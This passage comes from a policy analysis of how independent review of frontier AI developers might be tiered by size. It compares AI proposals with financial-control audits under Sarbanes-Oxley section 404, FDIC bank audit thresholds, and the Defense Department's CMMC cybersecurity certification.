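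Developers would pay for the IVOs' work through a fund run by the regulator, and no IVO could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. If the limit were 25%, an IVO with no other income would need at least four clients, which might be most of the industry. ARI would therefore adjust the limit to the size of the market. IVOs and government teams would also rotate between developers. The FRONTIER Act would give its licensed IVOs broad immunity from lawsuits, but ARI would allow limited protection at most, and only while the government was examining the same area.

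### Why the government would keep the harder judgement

Even in the third phase, IVOs would check only compliance. The government would always decide whether a framework was adequate. ARI reasons that compliance is a technical question with fixed, published criteria, whereas judgements about adequacy shape the next set of standards, so they are policy decisions that a public authority should make.

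ARI's argument is convincing on how much risk the public should bear, but less so on technical questions, such as whether a filter would stop a skilled attacker. A private expert could assess those without making policy. ARI also defines an adequate framework as one that meets the federal standards in force. Those standards are published too, so the two kinds of check differ less than ARI's argument implies.

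Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire enough experts, and they don't want to concentrate power over AI in a single institution. ARI replies that the likely shortage of experts is "one of volume, not competence". It would give the examiners dedicated funding and special powers over hiring and pay, perhaps by housing them in a national laboratory, and would bring in IVOs if the workload became too large.

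A government can build a capable team. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, according to Brundage and colleagues. Its American counterpart has far less. ARI's first phase would be especially vulnerable to a budget cut because nobody else would be examining developers during that phase.

Political pressure is a more serious problem. ARI says that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models without specifying its criteria. ARI proposes writing the criteria into law. An emergency order to stop a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

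These safeguards protect a developer from a hostile official better than they protect the public from an official who favours the developer. An administration that favoured a company could approve a weak framework, and no independent body would be responsible for pointing out that it was inadequate. The ban on lowering safety margins and states' freedom to pass stricter laws would limit the damage. But even a non-binding second opinion on adequacy would make such favouritism easier to detect.

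### Gottheimer's case for review before release

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, also wants government staff to examine powerful models, but before their release. On 17 November 2026 he argued that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His point about clearances is strong for some weapons, because if the facts needed to judge a model's answer are classified, a tester without clearance can't tell whether the answer is dangerous or merely wrong. The point has little bearing on checking whether a company followed its own procedures.

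Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Before first releasing a covered model or deploying a substantially modified version, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it and information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The agency would look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. When he announced the bill in September, Gottheimer said it "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation", as quoted in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

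The review would last 30 days and could be extended once by another 30. If a developer submitted a model on 1 March 2028, the NSA would have until 30 April to finish. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This protects a small company with a single product from waiting indefinitely, but if the agency were short of staff, dangerous models could reach the public without a completed review.

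The bill would go well beyond President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which sets up voluntary access for the government and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* points out that the bill also differs from the House discussion draft of the same month, which relied on private audits after training and gave no agency a veto over releases. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that an earlier Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have made testing at the Department of Energy compulsory above a compute threshold. That threshold would have applied to start-ups and large companies alike.

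### A small developer with a leading model

Suppose a forty-person company called Quill has no revenue but has found a more efficient way to train models. It spends $60 million and 8 × 10^25 operations training a model that matches the best one available two months earlier.

Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, Quill belongs to the most advanced group and should aim for AAL-2. Its auditor would need to be as independent as the auditor of a company a thousand times larger, and the audit might cost $1 million or more. But Quill would not have to hire an auditor unless a law or its customers required it.

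Quill's size does make a cheaper audit more informative. An AAL-1 audit usually reveals little about a company as a whole, because the company may have other models that the auditor never sees. Brundage and colleagues make an exception for a company that does almost nothing except develop the audited system, and Quill fits that description well. A regulator could reasonably accept a shorter audit of Quill while applying AAL-2's rules on independence, though the auditor would still struggle to detect deliberate concealment.

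ARI's blueprint wouldn't cover Quill, since the company falls below both the compute and the spending thresholds. The regulator would have to review the compute threshold regularly and eventually define frontier models by their capabilities. But the blueprint doesn't provide for a similar review of the $100 million spending condition, so Quill could still be left without an examiner even if the capability test were perfect.

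If Quill had instead spent $120 million and used 1.1 × 10^26 operations, government staff would examine it from the start, with no concession for its size. But it might not stay covered for long, because the spending test counts only the past year's spending. If Quill spent $120 million on training in 2027 and $30 million in 2028, it would no longer be covered at the end of 2028, even if millions of people still used its model.

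Spending has one practical advantage over capability. Quill can work out its training budget in advance, but it can't be sure how its model compares with the best until training is over. The first results would probably come from Quill's own tests, so the company would have a reason to make its model look less capable than it is.

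## Financial controls: how US listed companies and banks are tiered

AI developers have faced too little compulsory outside review for anyone to measure its costs or the problems it finds yet. US listed companies have faced a similar requirement for more than twenty years. Larger ones must have an outside auditor check their financial controls, while many smaller ones only have to check their own. Economists have compared companies that must have the audit with those that are exempt to find out whether it is worth the cost.

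### The two parts of section 404

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 404 covers internal control over financial reporting, the procedures a company uses to keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. Under section 404(a), managers assess every year whether these controls are effective and publish their conclusion. Under section 404(b), the company's outside auditor tests the controls and reports its own opinion, a step known as attestation. For an AI developer, the equivalent choice is between assessing its own safety framework and having an independent reviewer assess it.

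Suppose a company requires a second manager to approve every payment above $10,000. The auditor considers whether this rule would work if everyone followed it. It would fail, for example, if a clerk could avoid it by splitting a $30,000 payment into four smaller ones. The auditor also checks a sample of payments to see whether a second manager approved them. Attestation therefore covers both adequacy and compliance, while the Illinois AI audit covers only compliance. If the controls have a serious enough flaw, called a material weakness, managers cannot describe them as effective.

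A listed company pays its auditor, and a committee of its directors oversees the audit. But the auditor must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that sets auditing standards, inspects auditors' work and can punish them.

A company exempt from 404(b) still needs an outside audit of its annual accounts, and its auditor answers to the same oversight board as the auditors of larger companies. The auditor doesn't have to give an opinion on the company's financial controls. The exemption therefore narrows the review without allowing a less independent reviewer. Under most of the AI laws and bills, by contrast, an exempt developer has no outside reviewer.

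### Who is exempt

Whether a company needs attestation depends mainly on its public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. Companies with a float of at least $75 million have needed it since 2004. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, repeatedly postponed the requirement for smaller companies, and in 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act exempted them permanently.

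Congress also told the SEC to study how to reduce the burden on companies with floats between $75 million and $250 million. In 2011 the SEC's staff advised keeping the requirement for these companies. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal to widen the exemption, says the staff had found that costs were falling and that auditors made companies' reports more reliable.

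The JOBS Act of 2012 added an exemption for "emerging growth companies", which lasts for up to five years after a company first sells shares to the public. The annual revenue limit for these companies was originally $1 billion and is now $1.235 billion. A company can lose this status early if it exceeds that limit, issues too much debt or reaches a float of $700 million.

In 2020 the SEC also exempted companies with less than $100 million in revenue and a float below $700 million. The US Government Accountability Office's study *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) sets out the resulting tiers, which apply once a company has been filing public reports for a year.

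| Public float | Annual revenue | Outside attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Below $75 million | Any | Exempt |
| $75 million to below $700 million | Below $100 million | Exempt |
| $75 million to below $700 million | $100 million or more | Required, except for emerging growth companies |
| $700 million or more | Any | Required |

A biotechnology company with a float of $500 million and revenue of $20 million is therefore exempt, while a manufacturer with a float of $90 million and revenue of $150 million is not. The SEC had such biotechnology companies in mind in 2020, because they can spend years developing a drug before they sell anything, and a fixed compliance cost leaves them less money for research and hiring. The SEC also argued that companies with little revenue are less likely to make certain accounting errors, such as recording a sale too early.

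Larkspur, the imagined AI start-up with $1.2 billion in spending and $45 million in revenue, resembles the biotechnology company. The argument about cost applies to both, but the argument about risk applies only to the biotechnology company. A company with few sales has little revenue to misreport, while an AI model can be dangerous before it earns anything.

### The proposal to exempt most companies

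In May 2026 the SEC proposed requiring attestation only from companies that have had a public float of at least $2 billion for two years in a row and have filed public reports for at least five years. It estimates that 1,596 companies would become exempt, about 60% of those that now need attestation. The 1,146 companies that would remain in the top tier account for 93.5% of the total public float. As of 23 November 2026 the SEC expected to issue final rules in early 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026).

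The SEC hopes that lower costs will encourage more companies to list. Its chair, Paul Atkins, points out that US exchanges have about 4,700 listed companies, down from 7,800 in 1997. It is unclear whether the earlier exemptions helped. GAO reports one estimate that the JOBS Act made emerging growth companies about 33% more likely to complete a planned share offering. But the Act changed several rules at once, so nobody knows how much the exemption from attestation contributed.

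The five-year rule has attracted particular criticism because it ignores company size. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, notes that it would exempt GE Vernova, an energy company with 75,000 employees and a float of $144 billion. General Electric spun it off too recently for it to have five years of its own reports. GE Vernova already obtains attestation, so the rule would remove a check the company has shown it can manage.

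Some evidence supports lighter requirements for young companies. Allen (2025) told a congressional subcommittee that attestation may reduce innovation at young firms, and that such indirect costs may not depend on company size. But young companies can still cause harm.

State securities regulators and accountants have also objected. NASAA (2026), which represents the regulators, quotes the SEC's admission that investors would lose some information. NASBA (2026), the association of state accountancy boards, says investors already tend to overestimate how much work auditors do on controls, and might not realise that an exempt company's audit covers less. NASBA wants the SEC to explore other forms of assurance before it widens the exemption.

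### What attestation costs

Auditors don't usually charge separately for attestation, so researchers have to estimate its price from total audit fees. GAO identified 539 companies that lost their exemption between 2020 and 2022 and collected fee data for a random sample of 98. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost the exemption. Fees rose by a median of $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies pay for a trial run, and by $47,000 the year after.

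Some of this increase may simply reflect growth, because larger companies pay more for any audit. GAO therefore also estimated an equation for the 96 companies with revenue data, which in simplified form is

log(C) = a + b × log(R) + c × A + T

C is a company's audit fees in a given year and R is its revenue. A is 1 if the company needs attestation that year and 0 otherwise, and T accounts for changes that affect every company in the same year. Because the equation uses logarithms, losing the exemption multiplies fees by e^c. GAO found that fees were 19% higher without the exemption, which corresponds to e^c = 1.19.

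GAO acknowledges that the result has limits. The sample is too small to represent all listed companies, and it includes only companies that changed status. Their audit fees might have risen anyway, for instance because fast-growing businesses become more complicated to audit.

Audit fees are also only part of the cost. A biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would double its audit fees from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs. Published estimates of the total vary more than tenfold, largely because researchers count different things:

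| Estimate cited by the SEC | What it counts | Cost per company |
|---|---|---|
| Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) | Extra audit fees a year, companies worth less than $300 million | $73,165 |
| Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon (2017) | Extra audit fees a year | About $100,000 |
| SEC (2019) | All attestation costs a year | $210,000 |
| Earlier survey by SEC staff | Fees, consultants and staff time in the first year | $759,000 |
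| Lewis and White (2023) | The same, from four to seven biotechnology companies | About $800,000 |

Larger companies pay more for compliance in total but less as a share of revenue. In a survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, which GAO cites, internal compliance costs averaged $1 million to $1.3 million for companies with $1 billion to $10 billion in revenue, and about $1.8 million for larger ones. At those averages, a company with $2 billion in revenue might spend $1.2 million, or 0.06% of revenue, while one with $20 billion would spend 0.009%.

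Small companies bear some of this disproportionate cost in any audit. An earlier GAO report, described by Fox News, found that companies with a market value of $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents at companies worth more than $1 billion. Most of those small companies probably did not yet have to comply with section 404, so an exemption from attestation could remove only part of the burden. The accounting firm RSM US also doubts that removing attestation would reduce costs proportionately, because auditors still have to consider a company's controls when they audit its accounts.

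Attestation was most expensive in its first years. One study reviewed by GAO found that fees rose by more than 50% when companies first became subject to it between 2004 and 2007, compared with about 8% at companies already subject to it. The PCAOB issued its first standard for these audits in 2004 and replaced it in 2007 with one that dropped unnecessary procedures. The first clients of AI reviewers may likewise pay for work that later proves unnecessary.

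The trend since then is less clear. GAO's sample and the Protiviti surveys suggest that costs have been roughly flat in recent years. But a member of one company's audit committee told GAO that auditors spent 8,000 hours testing the company's controls in 2024, up from 3,000 in 2012, and that the fee had risen from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB's demands. PCAOB officials replied that neither the standard nor their approach to inspections had changed.

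### Is it worth the money to shareholders?

*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) is the best-known attempt to measure the net effect. A company with a float of $74 million is much like one with $76 million, but for several years only the second had to comply with section 404. The paper uses this arbitrary threshold to estimate the effects of compliance. It finds that compliance made companies report their earnings more cautiously but also imposed real costs, and that on balance it reduced the market value of small firms.

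The small US companies could postpone all of section 404, so the comparison combines the cost of managers' own assessments with the cost of attestation and doesn't measure the cost of outside review alone. Foreign companies with floats below $700 million could postpone only attestation, so Iliev used them for a second comparison, closer to the choice between self-assessment and an outside check. The delays also date from the early years of section 404, when compliance was expensive.

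*Economic consequences of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002* (Ivy Xiying Zhang, 2007) compared share prices when the SEC announced its postponements. Small companies that received a longer delay gained 1.3% in value relative to those that received a shorter one, according to the SEC's summary. For the median small company in the sample, worth $22 million, that is $286,000. Among larger companies, with a median value of $509 million, the difference was not statistically significant. This fits Iliev's result and a cost that matters less as a company grows.

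*Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay, 2017) gives more weight to the problems that arise without an auditor. Exempt companies avoid the $73,165 a year in extra fees. But according to a summary by the accounting firm Schneider Downs, they may have less reason to fix bad controls promptly, so the controls stay ineffective for longer.

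A rough calculation shows why studies can disagree about whether the benefits of attestation exceed its costs. Suppose an accounting failure would reduce the value of a $100 million company by 10%, or $10 million. If attestation costs $73,165 a year, it breaks even by preventing a failure that would otherwise have a 0.73% chance of happening each year. At $759,000 a year, that chance would have to be 7.6%.

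The SEC's figures for 2014 to 2016 suggest that in an average year 2.5% of exempt companies, excluding emerging growth companies, had to correct a material error in accounts they had already published, which is called a restatement. If each restatement cost 10% of a company's value, attestation at the lower price would have to prevent about three in ten of them to be worthwhile. At the higher price, it would not be worthwhile even if it prevented them all. Whether attestation is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on whether the price includes staff time and whether it is for the first year or a later one.

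Share prices also leave out benefits to other people. Fewer than 6% of exempt companies volunteered for attestation in 2024, which suggests that most managers thought it cost more than it was worth to them. But the SEC cautions that managers may ignore benefits to the wider market, such as greater confidence among investors. AI developers could likewise ignore benefits to others when deciding whether to use California's voluntary verification system.

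### What attestation catches

Researchers can use restatements to count failures, but the results are mixed. According to the SEC data in GAO's study, material restatements were about as common at exempt companies (2.5% a year) as at the next tier up, where attestation is compulsory (2.7%). The rate was 1.5% in the top tier and 4.0% at emerging growth companies, which are also exempt. Emerging growth companies are usually younger, so inexperience may explain their higher rate better than the lack of attestation does.

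A longer series from the data firm Ideagen Audit Analytics seems less favorable to the exemption. In 2023 exempt companies issued 62% of all restatements. If they still made up 49% of companies, the share that SEC officials gave GAO, they restated about 1.7 times as often as the others. However, this figure includes minor corrections as well as material ones, and doesn't separate the effect of exemption from that of company size. In 2020 the SEC made a fairer comparison by looking only at low-revenue companies, and found fewer serious restatements at those that needed attestation.

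GAO also examined a random sample of 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023. Of the 56 exempt companies, 41 (73%) reported both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 non-exempt companies (59%). Because every company in the sample had made an error, these figures can't show whether exempt companies make errors more often. They suggest only that bad controls are somewhat more likely to be involved when an exempt company makes an error.

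Auditors often miss serious weaknesses in the financial controls they check. In a 2023 study that GAO describes, auditors had warned of bad controls in advance at only 34% of the companies that later restated their accounts. The other 66% had received a favourable opinion, which the auditor revised after the problem became public. These auditors had detailed standards, full access and a regulator inspecting their work. AI auditors have none of these yet, so a clean report from one probably deserves less confidence.

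Investors seem to value the check. GAO cites studies in which emerging growth companies had wider gaps between the prices at which traders would buy and sell their shares, a common sign of uncertainty about what a company is worth. They also sold their first shares at a bigger discount. But these companies can withhold other information too, so the missing attestation may account for only part of the difference.

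The evidence that attestation is a heavier burden for small companies is stronger than the evidence that it makes their accounts more reliable. Srinivasan reviewed the first ten years of research on the Act and reached a similar conclusion. Financial reporting seemed to have improved, but the evidence that the Act had caused this was weak, and the Act's net effect on society remained uncertain.

### Companies that stay just below the line

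A threshold can also change how companies behave. Public float is the share price multiplied by the number of shares that outsiders hold. A company with 10 million such shares at $7.40 each has a float of $74 million. Selling another 500,000 shares at that price to build a factory would raise its float to $77.7 million, and it would then need attestation if its revenue were high enough. If it borrowed the money instead, it would stay exempt.

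If many companies make this choice, an unusual number will end up just below the threshold, a pattern economists call bunching. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, by Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman (2009), is among the studies that found bunching, according to the SEC. Iliev found it too. This is a problem for Iliev's comparison as well as for the law. If companies can choose their side of the threshold, those just below it may differ from those just above it in other ways, such as how much they expect an audit to cost or reveal.

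Later findings differ on whether bunching lasted. Dhammika Dharmapala (2022), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, found bunching just below $75 million from 2003 to 2009 but almost none from 2010 to 2015. This is surprising because Congress had just made the exemption permanent, which should have made it worth more than a series of delays. Bunching may have faded because attestation had become cheaper by then.

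*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu, 2024) found that companies bunched at three different float thresholds between 1992 and 2018, mainly by borrowing instead of issuing shares. This result and the earlier one can both be true, since the newer study covers a longer period and rules other than section 404.

AI developers could avoid a threshold more easily than listed companies can. The stock market determines a company's share price, but a developer decides how long to train a model. It could stop at 9.9 × 10^25 operations to stay below a 10^26 threshold, giving up only about 1% of the computing power. Staying below the $500 million revenue line in Illinois would be much harder, because the developer would have to turn away customers.

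### Banks and their audit committees

US banks have separate tiers based on total assets. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when an insured bank fails, set them in a regulation called Part 363. The largest banks, like large listed companies, must have an outside auditor attest to their financial controls. They also need a more independent audit committee, the group of directors that oversees the auditor.

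The FDIC raised the thresholds sharply from 1 January 2026.

| Requirement | Assets before 2026 | Assets now |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit of the annual accounts | $500 million | $1 billion |
| Managers' assessment of financial controls, and outside attestation | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Audit committee of outside directors, with a majority independent of management | $500 million to below $1 billion | $1 billion to below $5 billion |
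| Audit committee entirely independent of management | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Committee must include financial experts, have access to its own lawyers and exclude large customers | $3 billion | $5 billion |

A bank director generally doesn't count as independent if the bank paid them more than $120,000 for work such as consulting in any 12 months of the past three years. A director who earned $150,000 that way last year could still sit on the audit committee of a bank with $3 billion in assets, as long as most of the other members were independent, but not on the committee of a bank with $6 billion.

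Part 363 thus relaxes its independence requirement for smaller firms without removing it, which no American AI law or bill does below its threshold for outside review. The relaxation applies to the directors who supervise the auditor, not to the auditor. It resembles the EU code's concession that a small developer may have one board member oversee systemic risk. In both cases the main reason is a shortage of suitable people. The FDIC says small rural banks struggle to find and keep directors with the experience an audit committee needs.

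### Why the bank thresholds rose

The FDIC gives inflation as its general reason for updating old thresholds, and this explains the new threshold for audits. The FDIC's *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds* reports that consumer prices rose by 111% over three decades. Adjusted for that rise, the $500 million audit threshold that the FDIC chose in 1993 would now be about $1.06 billion.

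The FDIC chose the new $5 billion threshold for attestation to cover about the same proportion of banks as before. In 1993 the rule applied to about 1,000 of 14,000 banks, or 7%. After the FDIC last raised the threshold, to $1 billion in 2005, the rule applied to 600 of 8,900, again about 7%. Banks have since merged and grown, and a threshold of $5 billion brings the proportion back to that level. Inflation doesn't explain the increase, since even thirty years of it would have taken the threshold from $1 billion to only $2.1 billion.

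The banks still covered, those above $5 billion, hold about 89% of the industry's assets, compared with 75% for the banks covered in 1993, which strengthens the argument. The change releases more than 700 banks from attestation and about 780 from the FDIC's audit requirement. Some of them will have an audit anyway, because state law or the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires it or because they want one. In March 2025, 52% of the banks outside Part 363 had an audit.

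But a fixed percentage measures a bank's size against other banks, not the damage its failure could do. If every bank doubled in size in real terms, the same 7% would need attestation, although each exempt bank would have twice as much to lose. Brundage and colleagues' proposed definition of frontier AI has a similar weakness, since it compares each model with the best of the past year.

Some people who commented on the FDIC's plan feared that banks without an outside audit would send the agency unreliable financial reports. Others thought the plan too modest, including the Independent Community Bankers of America, which asked for an attestation threshold of $10 billion in a letter from Ledig. The FDIC refused to go higher because it relies on accurate accounts to judge whether a bank is sound.

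The FDIC will now adjust most of these thresholds automatically for consumer prices every two years, or sooner if prices rise by more than 8%. The thresholds will not fall if prices do, but the FDIC will subtract any fall in prices from later increases. Some commenters wanted the thresholds to follow the size of the economy, which grew by 299% over the three decades. By that measure, the 1993 threshold would now be almost $2 billion.

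Banks also complained that the threshold is abrupt. The FDIC measures a bank's assets on the first day of its financial year. A bank with $5.1 billion on 1 January 2027 would need attestation for that year even if it shrank to $4.8 billion by March. The SEC's proposal would make the threshold less abrupt for listed companies by averaging the share price over ten trading days and waiting until a company has been above the threshold for two consecutive years.

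### How far the comparison goes

Auditors of financial controls have used the same basic standard since 2007 and know what an effective control over payments looks like, so the price of an attestation that covers adequacy is fairly predictable. The price of an adequacy review for an AI developer is much harder to predict because there are no settled criteria.

Auditors also have far more potential clients than AI evaluators do. The SEC's figures imply that roughly 2,700 listed companies now need attestation, so an audit firm can often afford to lose a client over an adverse opinion. A specialist AI evaluator might have only three or four possible clients. Being paid by the company under review is therefore a smaller threat to an auditor's independence than to an AI evaluator's, and the record of section 404 is weak evidence of how well that arrangement would work for AI.

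A failure of financial controls mainly harms investors, who chose to buy the shares. They can demand a lower price when nobody has checked the controls, and can spread their money over many companies. Bank failures also harm people other than investors, but the FDIC insures depositors. The people an AI model might injure usually have no dealings with its developer, so they can't demand better terms if it skips an audit.

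This affects how much a regulator can safely exempt. The SEC can estimate how much investor exposure its proposal would keep in the top tier, because public float roughly measures what outside investors could lose. Companies holding 93.5% of float would remain there. Georgiev objects that this is little comfort to someone who owns shares in one of the other companies, but the figure at least indicates the overall exposure. An AI regulator that exempted every developer below $500 million in revenue couldn't make a similar estimate. Revenue wouldn't show whether those developers accounted for 1% of the catastrophic risk or half of it.

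## US defence contractors: independence set by the sensitivity of the information

The US Defense Department buys from thousands of very small companies whose information could do great harm in the wrong hands. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) therefore bases the reviewer's independence on the sensitivity of the information a contractor handles. A five-person machine shop with the drawings for a missile part would need the same kind of reviewer as a large manufacturer with the same drawings. In July 2026, however, the Department suspended the requirement for outside reviewers, mainly because of the cost to small firms.

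### Three levels and three kinds of reviewer

The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the rule that set up the current version of CMMC, covers two kinds of unclassified information. Federal contract information is information not meant for the public that a company receives or produces under a government contract. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is more sensitive, and a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to restrict how people handle it.

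| Status | Information | Security requirements | Who assesses | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Federal contract information | 15 basic ones | The contractor | Every year |
| Level 2, self-assessed | CUI | 110 | The contractor | Every three years |
| Level 2, certified | CUI in more critical or threatened programmes | The same 110 | An accredited private assessor | Every three years |
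| Level 3 | CUI that needs protection from expert, well-funded attackers | The same 110, plus 24 | A private assessor for the 110, then the government for the 24 | Every three years |

The two versions of Level 2 differ only in who checks the work. The FRONTIER Act would change both the reviewer and the question the reviewer answers, which makes it harder to tell what the extra independence costs or achieves.

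The Department decides which status a contract requires and announces it when it invites bids. Officials consider how critical the programme is, how sensitive the information is, how severe the cyber threat is and whether enough bidders could meet the requirement. The Department can also waive the requirement for a particular purchase. A shortage of qualified companies can therefore lead to a less independent check on equally sensitive information.

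A company that contracts directly with the Department must pass the requirement on to its subcontractors. If its contract calls for Level 3, any subcontractor that handles CUI needs at least a certificate from a private assessor. A subcontractor that handles only federal contract information can assess itself.

At every level, a senior official at the contractor must affirm that the company meets the requirements, both after the assessment and each year afterwards. At Levels 2 and 3, the company's status lapses without this affirmation. These statements have legal force even without an outside reviewer. Mondaq's *DoW Review Pauses Parts Of The CMMC Program* warns that an inaccurate self-assessment can lead to a claim under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that deceive the government to get its money. A small AI developer that misled the public in Illinois would face no comparable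 penalty under that state's AI law.

A contractor that needs a certificate chooses a private assessor from an online marketplace and pays it directly. Several rules still protect the assessor's independence. An accreditation body approved by the Department authorises and oversees assessors, and conflict-of-interest rules provide for a three-year gap between consulting and assessing. The assessor uploads its results to a government database, so the contractor's managers can't withhold them.

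A contractor can win a contract without a perfect score. If it earns at least 88 of the 110 points and meets certain critical requirements, it gets conditional status and 180 days to meet the remaining requirements. A second assessment then checks whether it has done so.

### Why the Department stopped relying on contractors' word

Contractors that handle CUI have had to meet the 110 requirements since the end of 2017. For most of them, the Department relied on a statement in their bids that they would do so. By October 2024, its own assessors had examined only 357 of the more than 220,000 companies that handle either kind of information.

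In 2019 the Department's Inspector General reported that contractors did not consistently implement the required security, and recommended that the Department start assessing them. The Department announced CMMC the same year. The finding doesn't show that all of the contractors who fell short had lied, because the earlier rules let a contractor admit that it had not met a requirement and write a plan for meeting it, with no fixed deadline.

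More recent evidence suggests the problem persisted. TrustedSec, a security consultancy, describes contractors that should have met the requirements years ago and were rushing to do so before an audit. In *The CMMC Pause is Not a Pass* (2026), Magna5 says it repeatedly finds that clients have incomplete documents and don't know which of their systems hold CUI. Both companies sell help with these problems, so they may exaggerate them, but their accounts fit the Inspector General's.

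The Department uses private assessors because it doesn't have enough staff to visit every contractor every three years. It reserves its own assessors for the relatively few companies in its highest-priority programmes. So the levels ration government assessors as well as matching the check to the risk.

### What the Department expected small firms to pay

The rule gives separate cost estimates for small firms, as the government defines them for each industry, and for all other firms. The estimated three-year totals per company are as follows.

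| | Small firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | $17,931 | $12,126 |
| Level 2, self-assessed | $37,196 | $48,827 |
| Level 2, certified | $104,670 | $117,768 |
| Level 3 assessment, on top of Level 2 certification | $12,802 | $44,445 |
| New security measures for Level 3 | $4.17 million | $33.46 million |

At Level 1 the small firm pays more than the large one. The Department assumes the small firm has to hire an outside technician at $260 an hour, while the large one uses its own specialist at $97.

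Both versions of Level 2 have the same requirements, so the difference between their costs is an estimate of how much an independent assessment adds. It is $67,474 for a small firm and $68,941 for a larger one. The assessor's fee for 120 hours of work makes up $31,234 of the small firm's extra cost. Most of the rest pays for the firm's director and its outside technicians to take part in the assessment.

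These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of the total is a fixed cost. Suppose certification costs *F* + *v* × *S*, where *F* is the fixed cost, *S* is the size of the company and *v* is the extra cost per unit of size. If the average larger firm is *k* times the size of the average small one, then

F = (k × 104,670 − 117,768) / (k − 1)

If larger firms are only twice the size of the small firm, the fixed cost *F* is $91,572, or 87% of what the small firm pays. If they are ten times the size, *F* is $103,215, or 99%. These figures depend on the Department's assumptions about hours and wages, which it made before any company had gone through the current process. Unless those assumptions are badly wrong, nearly all of the cost is fixed.

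A contractor with $2 million in yearly revenue would therefore spend about 1.7% of it on certification, while one with $200 million would spend 0.02%. The Department also expects the small firm's director to spend 126 hours on the assessment, about three working weeks, compared with 72 hours at a larger firm, which has other managers to share the work.

At Level 3, the review is a minor expense. A small firm might spend $4.17 million on the additional security measures over three years, and about $117,000 on both assessments. The government's assessors are the most independent reviewers, and they charge the contractor no fee because the government pays them.

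Despite these costs, the rule does not exempt small firms. In the second year of the phase-in, the Department expected 2,599 firms to need a private assessor, of which 1,926, or about three-quarters, were small. It expected 50 firms to go through Level 3, which the government assesses, and 45 of them were small.

### The small firms' objections

An earlier, stricter version of the programme, published in 2020, had five levels, required an outside certificate for every level, and gave contractors no extra time to fix problems. The Department received about 750 comments, many about the cost of certification. The Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency that supports small companies, raised similar concerns through its Office of Advocacy.

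In 2021 the Department cut the levels to three and dropped the requirements it had created for the programme. It let all companies at Level 1 and some at Level 2 assess themselves. Many small firms therefore faced less independent checking, but the Department based the change on the information a company handled, so large companies with the same information were treated the same way.

Commenters had also complained that the original cost estimates were too low. The Department agreed and added money to the estimates for consultants, outsourced technology staff and more preparation. The Department says the Office of Advocacy was satisfied with the planned revisions in 2022. But when the Department proposed the new rule in December 2023, the office filed another letter about small businesses' concerns, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *DOD Issues Final CMMC Rule* (2024). The final rule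 extended the first phase by six months. Friedman (2025), in *DOD considers costs for small businesses to comply with CMMC AQ requirements*, reports that the Department also defended the gradual rollout as a way to limit costs for small firms.

The Department did not count the cost of meeting the requirements at Levels 1 and 2. It argued that contractors should already have paid for this, because earlier contract clauses required it. That is reasonable for companies that had complied, but a company bidding for its first defence contract has to pay for both the security and the assessment at about the same time.

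### The suspension in 2026

Self-assessments became a condition of some contracts on 10 November 2025. Under the schedule given by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, private certification at Level 2 would have followed on 10 November 2026, government assessment at Level 3 a year later, and full coverage of the relevant contracts in November 2028.

On 13 July 2026, four months before private certification was due to start, the Department suspended it and all later phases. MeriTalk's *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms* quotes the Department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blaming "prohibitive compliance costs" and "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity". HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* notes that the Department had delayed the programme before, but never after the revised version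 had been written into contracts. Contractors must still meet their security duties and assess themselves, and the Department still plans to carry out some assessments of its own.

The Department relied partly on the SBA, which supported the suspension. Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* reports the SBA's claim that compliance affects more than 100,000 small businesses and can cost a single business almost $600,000. That is nearly six times the Department's own estimate for certification, though the SBA's figure probably also includes the cost of the security measures.

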